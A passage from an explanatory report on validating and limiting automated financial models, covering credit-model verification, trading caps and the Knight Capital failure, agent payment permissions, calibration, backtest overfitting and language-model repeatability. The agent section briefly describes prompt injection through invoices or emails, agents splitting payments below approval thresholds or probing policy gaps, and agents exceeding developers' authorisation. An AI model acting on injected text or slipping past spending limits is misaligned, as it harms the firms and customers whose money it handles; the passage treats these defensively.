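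Tree models need different tools. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, searched tree models for places where the output jumps and then jumps back as one input rises slightly. In lending, a glitch could mean that the model approves one applicant but refuses two otherwise identical applicants, one with a slightly higher income and one with a slightly lower income. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) concerns ground movement in earthquakes, but its method of proving monotonicity would work for a credit model of the same type.

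| Model | Property | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit network, up to 50 neurons | Gender or age never changes a decision made with confidence above 0.5 | Proved in 10 to 11 seconds | *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* |
| Five German credit networks, 9 to 124 neurons | Age group never changes the decision | Proved for 33% to 99.8% of possible inputs, in up to 32 seconds | Kim and colleagues |
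| Reoffending network, 10,000 neurons but only six inputs | Race never changes the decision | Proved for 97.6% of possible inputs, in 101 seconds | Kim and colleagues |
| Earthquake model, 100 trees | Monotonic in one input | Proved, in under a second per tree | *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* |
| Various tree models, up to 1,000 trees | No glitches | Most searches finished within about 1.5 hours and found glitches in almost every model | Chandra and colleagues |

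The percentages for the networks are shares of all possible combinations of inputs (about 435 trillion for the German credit data), not of real applicants. The two credit networks that scored above 99% were also the least accurate of the five, at 69% and 71%. Since 70% of the people in that dataset are good risks, approving everyone would be about as accurate, and a network that approves nearly everyone will rarely treat two people differently. A proof covers only the property proved. For example, a model that gave every applicant a 5% chance of default would satisfy every property in the table.

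Verification is easier when developers train the model to have the property. The earthquake model took 480 seconds to verify as a whole, but far less tree by tree. Checking tree by tree works only if each tree obeys the constraint separately. Without such training, proofs often fail. In one set of networks that *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) describes, the verification program found unfair decisions in 19, reached no answer on six and certified none. *SMiLE* (2025) presents a way to enforce monotonicity, fairness and robustness during training, though its main network for monotonicity has fewer than 200 neurons.

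Faster computers will help only to a limited extent. Chandra and colleagues proved that finding glitches in tree models is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the model. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking a neural network for monotonicity is as hard as proving that small changes to an input cannot change its output. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) made such proofs practical for models with hundreds of deep trees by accepting a guaranteed bound instead of an exact answer.

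Even a network of 10,000 neurons is tiny compared with a language model, which also accepts any text as input. For language models and agents, a firm has to rely mainly on limits outside the model.

### Caps on single actions and on totals

Trading firms have the most experience with limits enforced outside the model. A pre-trade check is a program that inspects each order before it reaches the market. It can reject orders that exceed a maximum size (a cap) or are priced too far from the current market price (a price collar). A kill switch cancels all outstanding orders and blocks new ones.

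A cap on each order does not limit the total. If the cap is $50,000, a program that sends 2,000 orders can still buy $100 million of shares. The firm also needs a limit on the running total, and that total has to include orders still waiting in the market. Otherwise, a program that has used $9 million of a $10 million limit could send another 100 orders of $50,000 before the first one goes through, and end up with $14 million.

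The same applies to loans, only more slowly. If the example lender allows 100 automatic approvals a day, the most it can lose on one day's loans is $600,000. But if defaults take a year to appear, it could have made about 25,000 loans by then and lose up to $150 million. When outcomes arrive this late, the lender needs both a daily cap and a cap on all the loans whose outcomes it doesn't yet know.

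### Knight Capital

The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 because its limits could not stop its orders. Knight's system, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, was ordinary software rather than AI. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the American securities regulator.

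In late July 2012, a technician copied new code to seven of Knight Capital's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code had originally counted the shares bought and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the code. On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending orders to the market long after it should have stopped. In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own.

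The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on order size would probably have caught very few of them. Knight's 9.5% price collar did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. At the average pace that morning, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second.

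People were too slow to make up for this. Knight's monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error in the old code, and nobody acted on them. Then, while trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to run the old code too. The SEC's order mentions comparing the orders leaving the system with those that entered it, a control that would have been simple to automate.

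### Trading rules in the United States and the European Union

Knight had broken an American rule, 15c3-5, that took effect in 2011. It requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that would exceed a preset total for a customer or the firm, and orders that look wrong because of their price or size or because they are duplicates. Brokers must review the controls every year, and their chief executives must certify them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule.

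The European Union's rules are more specific. A 2017 regulation under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have price collars, maximum order values and volumes, and a limit on the number of messages they send to the market. They must also have a kill switch and a throttle that disables a trading strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a staff member turns it back on. A throttle can stop failures like Knight's, in which a faulty server repeated the same action millions of times.

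### What happens after the stop

A kill switch prevents new trades, but the firm still holds whatever it has already bought. Stopping can even add to the risk if the program was selling shares to offset a loss elsewhere, because the firm is then exposed to that loss.

Control engineers handle a similar problem with the Simplex design. A complex controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, verified controller as a backup. A monitor switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could not recover.

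For a trading program, the fallback might be a rule that sells the holdings gradually. If it can sell $5 million of shares a day without moving the price much, and the firm wants to be out within two days, the monitor has to switch to the fallback when holdings reach $10 million. At $50 million, selling would take ten days. The $10 million limit is only an estimate, and the firm should set it on the low side, because buyers may disappear in a crash. A trader therefore can't prove that the fallback will work, as engineers often can when they know the physics of their machine. A lender's fallback is easier to arrange, because it can send every application to a person for a day at little cost.

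### Permissions for agents

An instruction such as "never pay more than $500" does not reliably limit an agent's payments. The language model processes the instruction as text, along with everything else it reads, and may not follow it. An attacker can also hide instructions in an invoice or email that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. The firm needs to put the limit in a separate program that the agent cannot change, and keep the payment system's passwords there too, so that the agent can make payments only through that program.

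*AgentCap* (2026) describes a design of this kind, with a banking policy as an example. When the agent asks to use a tool, a policy program checks whether the agent may use it for the stated purpose and where each detail of the request came from. If the request passes, the program issues a token, and a gateway carries out the action only after verifying the token. Because it tracks these sources, the program can allow a payment the user requested and refuse one whose recipient came from a document the agent read. The program also records each refusal and lowers the agent's trust score, so repeated attempts to find a gap in the policy become visible.

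Spending limits for agents have the same weakness as caps on single orders. If payments above $1,000 need a person's approval, an agent can make ten payments of $900 without it. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that make payments, combines a cap on each payment with running totals for the day, week and month, including money already set aside for pending payments. Anything that no policy allows goes to review. A payment goes through if any one of the agent's policies permits it, so each added policy can only widen what the agent may do, however narrow it looks. *AESP* requires a person to authorise any change that broadens the agent's permissions.

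*SoK* (2026), a survey of security for agents that buy and sell, points out that loose spending policies allow large unauthorised payments, while tight ones block legitimate work. It favours permissions tied to a single task over standing access to an account. A firm that adopts such limits should measure both kinds of error on its own payments, because a test that counted only successful attacks would give a perfect score to a policy that refused every payment. The firm should also try to get round the limits itself, since in several incidents in 2026, agents run by AI developers went beyond what the developers had authorised.

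Having a person approve more payments is also only a partial solution. If an agent makes 10,000 payments a day and 2% need approval, one reviewer working eight hours has less than two and a half minutes to review each one. The National Law Review reports that the OCC, which supervises American national banks, warned its examiners in November 2026 that high-volume approvals may weaken oversight.

### When every action is permitted

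A decision can satisfy every limit and still be bad. An agent might pay an approved supplier the correct amount, from the correct account, for goods that never arrived. Or suppose the example loan model repeats its earlier mistake and approves 100 applicants, estimating a 3% chance of default for each when the true chance is 15%. All the applicants are within the input limits, the model satisfies its monotonicity constraints, and 100 approvals are within the daily cap. The lender would still lose $39,000 on average. Halving the cap would halve that loss, but it would also halve the profit on days when the estimates are right. To find out whether they are right, the lender has to compare them with how many borrowers later default.

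## Testing predictions against what happened

Before relying on the model, the lender can compare its predictions with the known outcomes of past loans held back from the model's training. How much the lender learns depends on which loans it holds back and how many of them defaulted.

### Random samples and later periods

A random sample of held-back loans comes from the same months as the training loans, which can make the model look more accurate than it is. If a large employer closed in March 2023 and many of its workers defaulted, a model trained on some of those workers' loans will predict the rest well. An out-of-time test removes this advantage. The lender might train the model on loans made up to the end of 2023 and test it on loans made in 2024.

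In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on customers of Nykredit, a Danish lender. They developed three models on borrowers from 2017 to 2019, then tested them on held-back borrowers from the same period and on 177,338 borrowers from 2021 to 2024. Their main measure was AUC, a ranking score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

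| Model | AUC, same period | AUC, later period | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on monthly summaries | 0.8902 | 0.8823 | 0.0079 |
| Boosted trees on monthly summaries | 0.8940 | 0.8852 | 0.0088 |
| Logistic regression on daily account histories | 0.8996 | 0.8901 | 0.0095 |

The falls were small, about 2% of each model's advantage over guessing, and the models' ranking did not change. But these borrowers had all held a loan for at least a year, so the models could use their recent account behaviour. A model that scores new applicants has less information to use, and its performance may fall more.

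Comparisons on other data have found larger gaps. On the industry datasets in *TabReD* (2024), models did worse on later cases than on random ones, and boosted trees lost part of their lead, so testing on random cases can lead to choosing the wrong model. For signals from financial news, *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026) reports that scores on random samples were between 1 and 6.5 times those on later periods. Complex models with many inputs had the largest gaps. Random sampling doesn't always raise scores, though. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), it raised the AUC by an average of 0.023 on 14 non-financial datasets with real dates, but only 57% of those datasets showed any increase.

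An out-of-time test can also mislead if the newest loans have not had time to fail. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, started with 1.16 million LendingClub loans from 2018 to 2020 and kept only those that borrowers had fully repaid or the company had written off. That removed 859,320 loans on which borrowers were still making payments. Since the loans ran for three or five years, most of the finished ones must have ended early, which makes the sample unrepresentative. A lender can avoid this by checking whether each borrower defaulted within a fixed period, such as 12 months, and leaving out any newer loans, although the test still covers only people the lender accepted.

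A test on one later period also covers only one set of economic conditions. *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2024) instead tests one-year-ahead predictions for every year from 2008 to 2022, which shows how much the results vary from year to year.

### Ranking and calibration

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted probability of default than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Suppose the model gave two defaulters 12% and 5%, and three borrowers who repaid 2%, 4% and 8%. The defaulter has the higher figure in five of the six pairs of a defaulter and a repaying borrower, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Lenders often quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is 2 × AUC − 1.

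The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If the model halved every probability, its AUC would stay the same, but a lender with a 9.1% cutoff would approve many more people. The lender therefore also needs the model to be calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

Suppose the example loan model learned from good years, and default rates have since doubled for everyone:

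| Applicants | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Decision | Expected profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1% | 2% | Approve | $2,136,000 | $1,872,000 |
| 3,000 | 4% | 8% | Approve | $1,008,000 | $216,000 |
| 2,000 | 8% | 16% | Approve | $144,000 | −$912,000 |
| 1,000 | 15% | 30% | Refuse | – | – |

The lender expected about $3.3 million and made about $1.2 million. With correct probabilities, it would have refused the third group and made $2.1 million. The AUC is 0.76 in both cases, so a reviewer who checked only the ranking would see no difference between a model that loses $912,000 on the third group and one that avoids the loss.

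In a real crisis, a credit score can keep ranking borrowers almost as well as before while default rates change sharply. According to *Credit Scores* (2024), the Gini coefficient of the conventional American credit score, which measures how well it ranks borrowers by risk, stayed above 0.7 until early 2011 and then fell only to about 0.69. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) measured the share of American mortgages that fell at least 90 days behind in the two years after their first anniversary. The share was 1.3% for mortgages made in 2004, 9.8% for those made in 2007 and 0.4% for those made in 2010.

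To check calibration, reviewers group loans by predicted probability of default and compare the predicted and actual default rates in each group. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. In the table it is 4.7 percentage points. This average is a poor measure of the cost because the widest gap is in the last group, whose applicants the lender refuses anyway. All of the avoidable loss comes from the third group, so reviewers should look most closely at gaps that move applicants across the approval threshold.

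Testing a model on a random sample can hide calibration errors that later data would reveal. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compares random and later test samples for models that predict clicks on advertisements. In one comparison, the AUC was about the same on both, but the random sample understated a logistic regression's calibration error by half. Loan models are likely to have the same problem because default rates change over time. In the LendingClub data that *CredWise* (2026) uses, the default rate was 19.7% for 2007 to 2016, 23.1% for 2017 and 15.8% for 2018, though unfinished loans may have distorted the 2018 figure.

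Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. It reflects both ranking and calibration, but it depends on how common defaults are. A model that gives everyone the correct average probability scores 0.038 when 4% of borrowers default and 0.010 when 1% do. All three Nykredit models had better Brier scores in the later period even though their rankings had worsened, probably because fewer borrowers defaulted. The score is useful for comparing models on the same loans, but not for comparing one model across years.

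If the ranking is still good, the lender can correct the probabilities without retraining the model. It takes recent loans with known outcomes and fits two numbers, a and b, in

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the old probability and q the new one. As long as b is positive, the order stays the same. The weakness, as Tan points out, is that recalibration for a crisis needs outcomes from that crisis, which arrive too late.

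### How much a test can establish

If a fraction p of n test loans default, an approximate 95% interval for the true default rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a 4% default rate and 10,000 loans, the interval is 3.6% to 4.4%. For a slice of 200 loans with the same default rate, it is 1.3% to 6.7%. The formula is rough when there are only eight defaults. The Wilson interval is better and gives 2.0% to 7.7%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many loans.

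The default rate in a slice is inconclusive if the interval around it crosses the approval line. Suppose a lender breaks even at a default rate of 9.1%. If 14 borrowers in a slice of 200 default, the rate is 7% and the approximate interval is 3.5% to 10.5%, so the lender can't tell whether it makes money on these borrowers. With 600 loans and the same 7% rate, the top of the interval would be just below 9.1%.

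Even a large sample can be too small to show which of two good models is better. On the 177,338 later borrowers, Brunholm and colleagues found an AUC gap of 0.0049 between the daily-history model and boosted trees, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The number of defaults limits the precision of such a comparison, and few of these borrowers defaulted.

For an agent, the expected number of failures may be zero, and the formula then wrongly gives an interval of zero width. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. So if an agent makes 3,000 test payments without a mistake, the lender can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. That may not be low enough, because an agent that makes 10,000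 payments a day could still make ten bad ones.

The trials also have to be independent. If a tester wrote 30 payment requests and made 100 small variations of each, the agent might treat all the variations of a request alike. The test would then be worth closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the bound would be around 10%. Defaults aren't independent either, so the interval of 3.6% to 4.4% allows for chance within the period tested but not for the effect of unemployment doubling.

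### A structured validation

Sudjianto and Zhang put these tests into a wider procedure for banks. Reviewers first examine the model's data, inputs and method, and retrain it on resampled data and with different random seeds to see whether it gives similar results. They then compare its predictions with outcomes, and monitoring continues after the bank starts using the model. The comparison with outcomes has four parts:

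1. Reviewers look for weak segments. They break down the errors by features such as loan type and credit score, then find the ranges of values where the errors concentrate. High errors on both training and test cases suggest that the model is too simple for that segment. High errors on test cases alone suggest that it has memorised its training data.
2. They assess reliability, using calibration plots, Brier scores and conformal prediction.
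3. They add small amounts of noise to the inputs to find out whether the predictions change too much.
4. They test resilience by comparing results across time periods and segments, simulating extreme conditions and measuring how far the inputs have drifted.

If reviewers check 50 segments against 95% intervals, they should expect two or three to look wrong by chance, so they should retest a suspicious segment on fresh loans before changing the model. Automated searches for weak segments make chance findings even more common.

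Lenders often measure drift with the population stability index. They find the share of cases in each band of an input now (a) and in the training data (b), then add up (a − b) × ln(a/b) across the bands. Suppose low, middle and high earners made up 30%, 50% and 20% of the training data, and now make up 45%, 40% and 15% of applicants. The index is 0.061 + 0.022 + 0.014, or about 0.10. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 require no action and values above 0.25 require a review.

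The index needs no repayment outcomes, so the lender can calculate it every month. But it treats each input separately, so it misses changes in how inputs combine. Qian and colleagues accounted for combinations by training a second model to tell older loans from newer ones, which it did easily, with an AUC of 0.968. But using that model to choose which older loans to validate on raised the default model's AUC on the newer loans only from 0.7237 to 0.7327. Neither method can detect a change in how borrowers with the same recorded features behave.

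### Stress tests

A stress test measures how the model behaves in conditions worse than those in an ordinary test sample. In the mildest version, the lender changes only the inputs. It could vary every applicant's income at random by up to 5%, run the applications again and count the decisions that change. A jump from 3% to 15% deserves more attention than a small change near the 9.1% line.

Replaying a past crisis is a harder test because the outcomes are real. Tan trained models on mortgages issued up to 2005 and tested them on mortgages issued from 2007 to 2009. Retraining the baseline model with a different random seed changed its AUC on the crisis loans by as much as 0.014, more than the gap between any two of the Nykredit models. Increasing the number of payment-history measures from three to six cut this variation to 0.001 and raised the AUC by 0.016.

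Tan also tried giving the models two economic series, unemployment and house prices. Adding them as ordinary inputs lowered the AUC in the crisis by 0.002, probably because unemployment in the training years ranged only from 4.4% to 5.6%, and tree models cannot extrapolate to the 10% it later reached. Using them instead to adjust how the model weighed each borrower's payment history raised the AUC by 0.015 to 0.021. On a second set of mortgages, the gain was 0.006 to 0.013.

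An imposed scenario can cover a crisis that has not happened yet, but the lender has to make more of the assumptions itself. If the loan model has no input for unemployment, a scenario with 10% unemployment does not change its predictions. The lender must first translate the scenario into lower incomes and more missed payments, and even then the model applies relationships it learned in normal times. More crudely, the lender can assume that every default probability doubles. Applicants with a predicted default probability above 4.5% then become unprofitable, and the lender can count how many of its loans lie between 4.5% and 9.1%.

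### What happened to models in 2020

The pandemic tested banks' models in conditions that were absent from their training data. In a Bank of England survey in August 2020, about 35% of banks reported a negative effect on the performance of their machine-learning models (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). The sample was 32 banks, according to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*, so about 11 banks reported a negative effect. Banks rated effects only as small or large, so the survey did not measure how much accuracy the models lost.

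Bholat and colleagues attribute the decline to rising unemployment and to mortgage forbearance, which let borrowers postpone payments. Banks had to recalibrate traditional models too. The Bank of England's follow-up, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, called for more continuous monitoring and validation because static tests had not been enough.

Forbearance also made the recorded outcomes unreliable. A borrower who can't pay but is allowed to postpone payments may not be recorded as late, so a model that correctly predicted trouble looks too pessimistic. Defaults could rise even with government support. *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites research on marketplace loans in which the probability of default rose from 5.6% to 7.9%. At the example lender's prices, that increase would cut the average profit per loan from $230 to $79.

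Later work has not found a type of model that reliably withstands such shifts. In *PDx* (2025), a study of digital lending, tree-based models identified defaulters best but needed frequent updates, while logistic regressions and neural networks deteriorated more. This is in some tension with *TabReD*, where boosted trees did worse relative to other models on later data. Tan's method for using economic data was also tested on two sets of mortgages from 2020 and 2021. On one, its gain was only a quarter to a third of what it had been in the crisis, and on the other it showed no clear gain over the baseline.

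Evidence is mixed on whether training on both good and bad years helps. In a paper for the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, Kiefer and Mayock studied millions of American mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. According to regreport.info's *Paper implies 'significant source of risk' for lenders* (2020), they found that accuracy fell rapidly when economic conditions differed from those in the training data. More varied training data partly solved this for traditional statistical models but generally did not help the machine-learning ones.

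### Trading strategies and repeated trial

Trading firms test strategies with backtests, which calculate what a strategy would have earned on past prices. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. If a researcher runs thousands of backtests on the same price history, the best result will look good even if none of the strategies is better than chance.

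*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gives a formula from Bailey and López de Prado for the Sharpe ratio to expect from the best of N independent strategies without skill:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratio estimates, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For 100 strategies and one year of data:

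1. A strategy with no skill has a true ratio of zero, and one year of data estimates the annual ratio with a standard deviation of about 1, so √V is 1.
2. Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/100) is 2.33.
3. Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/271.8) is 2.68.
4. The weighted sum is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5.

Luck alone should give the best of 100 strategies an annual ratio of 2.5, which investors would normally regard as excellent. The best of 10 would reach about 1.6 and the best of 1,000 about 3.3. Five years of data would bring the figure for 100 strategies down to 1.1, but long histories are scarce. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that a strategy with a ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data before a researcher can be 99.9% confident that its performance is not noise.

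The deflated Sharpe ratio compares a strategy's result with SR₀ instead of with zero:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4) )

SR and SR₀ are now per period, such as per day, and T is the number of periods. The denominator adjusts for non-normal returns, using their skewness γ₃ and kurtosis γ₄ (0 and 3 for normal returns). A DSR of 0.95 means that a strategy whose true ratio was only SR₀ would show a ratio below SR 95% of the time.

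Suppose a researcher reports an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.0 over 252 trading days with normal returns. If this was the only strategy tried, SR₀ is zero and the DSR is above 0.99. If it was the best of 100 independent strategies, the DSR is 0.68, which is weak evidence. If the researcher tried 100 but reports only 10, the DSR is calculated as 0.92. The price data are identical in all three cases, so a reviewer cannot detect the understatement from the backtest.

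*What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) therefore takes the number of trials from a ledger in which software records every strategy evaluation, including each round of refinement. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* had 545 recorded trials and only 139 test days, which put SR₀ at 0.26 per day (about 4.1 annualised), well above the Sharpe ratio of any of its strategies.

Even an honest count of trials can be hard to interpret because the formula assumes they are independent. A hundred versions of one strategy with slightly different settings may amount to only a few independent trials. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) describes a way to group similar trials and count the groups. In *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019), this reduced 2,304 trials to nine. The strategy's monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09 was still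 below the 0.11 expected from luck, giving a DSR of 0.40. If all 2,304 trials had been counted as independent, with the same variance, the threshold would have been about 0.25. Grouping makes the test much easier to pass, so reviewers should check how the researcher grouped the trials.

Another test checks whether choosing the strategy with the best backtest works at all. Researchers split the price history into blocks, pick the best strategy on half of the blocks, check its rank on the other half, and repeat this for many splits. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the winner ranks below the median on the unused half. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) points out that this test applies only when the researcher is choosing among several strategies.

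None of these corrections accounts for mistakes in the backtest software. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) reports that the same strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different programs, even after passing every correction for repeated trials. Running an important strategy through a second program is an easy way to check for such differences.

The firm can also hold back the most recent prices and test the chosen strategy on them once. If the strategy fails and the researcher revises it and tests it on them again, those prices have become part of the search, just as an out-of-time sample does when a lender tries 20 loan models on it. If the strategy uses a language model, the model may already have seen what happened to those prices in its training text, even before the first test.

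## Testing language models for repeatability and remembered history

A test on past cases is of little use to a firm if the model might give a different answer to the same case next time, or if its training data included the outcomes. Language models can have both problems, which are rare in ordinary scoring models. For example, a language model could approve an application on Monday and refuse an identical one on Tuesday, or "predict" a bankruptcy that was reported in its training data.

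### Temperature

The probabilities for the next word fragment come from scores that the language model calculates:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of fragment i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. Suppose the model must answer "approve" or "refuse" and gives them scores of 2 and 1. The software picks "approve" 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2. At zero, it always picks the highest-scoring fragment, so the same prompt (the text given to the model) should always produce the same answer. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) cautions that this is true "at least theoretically".

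In practice, rounding can make a model respond differently to the same prompt. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. The result would be repeatable if the order never changed, but providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order. If two fragments are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

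*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero. The lab identified changing batch sizes as the main cause. When it rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, the model gave identical answers, but a bank that rents a model from a provider can't make that change itself.

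The temperature setting may also have no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature but ignores it. Han (2026) found in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets the temperature to zero. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro took identical actions in over 99% of runs even at a temperature of 0.7, until the researchers changed a second setting that also controls sampling. A tester therefore has to repeat requests to find out what a setting does.

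### Whether small models repeat themselves better

Khatchadourian and Franco gave five models three financial tasks: answering questions about the annual filings of three American banks, writing database queries, and summarising information for clients. They ran each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs in total, and counted two answers as identical only if every character matched. The results at temperature zero were:

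| Model | Questions on filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3, 8 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

With only 16 runs, these percentages are imprecise. The 95% interval is 81% to 100% for a perfect score and 3.5% to 36% for GPT-OSS. The small models became less consistent at a temperature of 0.2, where Qwen's score on the filings fell to 56%.

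Khatchadourian and Franco concluded that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work because larger ones are inherently less repeatable. Five models are too few to show that. Only one had 120 billion parameters, and it did badly even on database queries, where the 70-billion-parameter model was perfectly repeatable. Something else about that model, or about how the provider ran it, could explain the result.

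Later work doesn't confirm the claim about size. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the fragment probabilities varied between runs by similar amounts in four Gemma 3 models, which ranged from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* ran agents five times on each of 20 questions at temperature zero. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions per question and GPT-5 took 1.4, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same sequence in all five runs of each question.

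Large models appear even more repeatable when testers compare their decisions instead of their text. Han gave models 32 invented cases about loans, trades, money laundering and portfolios. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a local computer gave its usual decision in all 320 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 319 of 320 runs, and Claude Opus 5 in 959 of 960. Opus 5 is almost certainly far larger than 8 billion parameters. In its one exception, it referred a clear credit approval to a person and gave a plausible reason.

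Some evidence favours small models for repeatability. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the same decision on every run for 94% to 100% of cases, compared with 84% to 86% for a 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model and 64% to 94% for commercial models. But the small models ran locally, eight times per case, while the commercial ones ran on their providers' computers, three times per case. More runs make full agreement less likely. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will agree on 73% of cases, but eight runs will agree on only 43%. The study also can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the service running it, so a lender has to test the model on the service it will use.

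### The same decision by a different route

An agent can reach the same decision after looking at different evidence. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, gave two agents 100 invented cases, half of them suspicious transactions and half errors in financial data, and ran each case three times. For each case, he measured the share of runs that matched the most common result:

| Agent | Decision | Tools used, in order | Tools, inputs and results |
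|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95% | 69% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 67% | 45% |

Some of the differences were only in how the agent worded a reason, but others affected what information the agent found. In one case, Claude searched for earlier fixes to a similar error in each of three runs. Two runs found a record of 50 earlier cases, while the third used a slightly different search term and found nothing. Claude referred the error to a person in all three runs, so a test that compared only decisions would have missed the difference.

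Incomplete records can also make an agent look consistent. Khatchadourian deleted every tool call from the records of 48 runs, and the records still agreed perfectly because they were all missing the same entries. A firm should compare the agent's log with a separate record kept by the tools.

### Harmless changes of wording

A model that repeats itself exactly may still respond differently to a small change in the prompt. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs at temperature zero in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Small changes to the prompt raised these figures to 57% and 27%. Many of the distinct outputs may have meant the same thing, so the figures are a poor guide to how many decisions would change.

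Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, measured the effect on correct answers. Despite the name, they used general multiple-choice tests rather than credit data. They kept the questions the same and varied the standing instructions, for example by asking the model to be concise or to check its answer carefully. For each of 13 models, they calculated the standard deviation of its scores:

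σ = √( Σₖ (Sₖ − μ)² / (K − 1) )

Here Sₖ is the score with version k of the instructions, μ is the average score, and K is the number of versions. For scores averaged over three tests, the standard deviation ranged from 0.63 points for ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Flash to 2.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini's standard deviation was 11 points on one of the three tests, so an average over many tasks can hide how unstable a model is on the task that matters to the firm.

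Song and colleagues also give each model a grade, from AAA for the most stable quarter to BBB for the least stable. Because the grades are relative, a quarter of the models would receive AAA even if all of them were unstable. A low standard deviation also doesn't show that individual answers stayed the same. A model could score 80% with each of two versions of the instructions but get different questions right, so a lender should count the applications whose decision changes between versions.

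### Measuring the spread of answers

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, treat each answer as one draw from a range of possible answers and estimate that range by repetition:

1. The tester fixes the prompt and settings, then runs the prompt many times, each time in a new session.
2. The tester sorts the replies into decisions, such as "approve", "refuse" and "refer", and calculates the share of each.
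3. The tester changes the prompt in one way and repeats the process.
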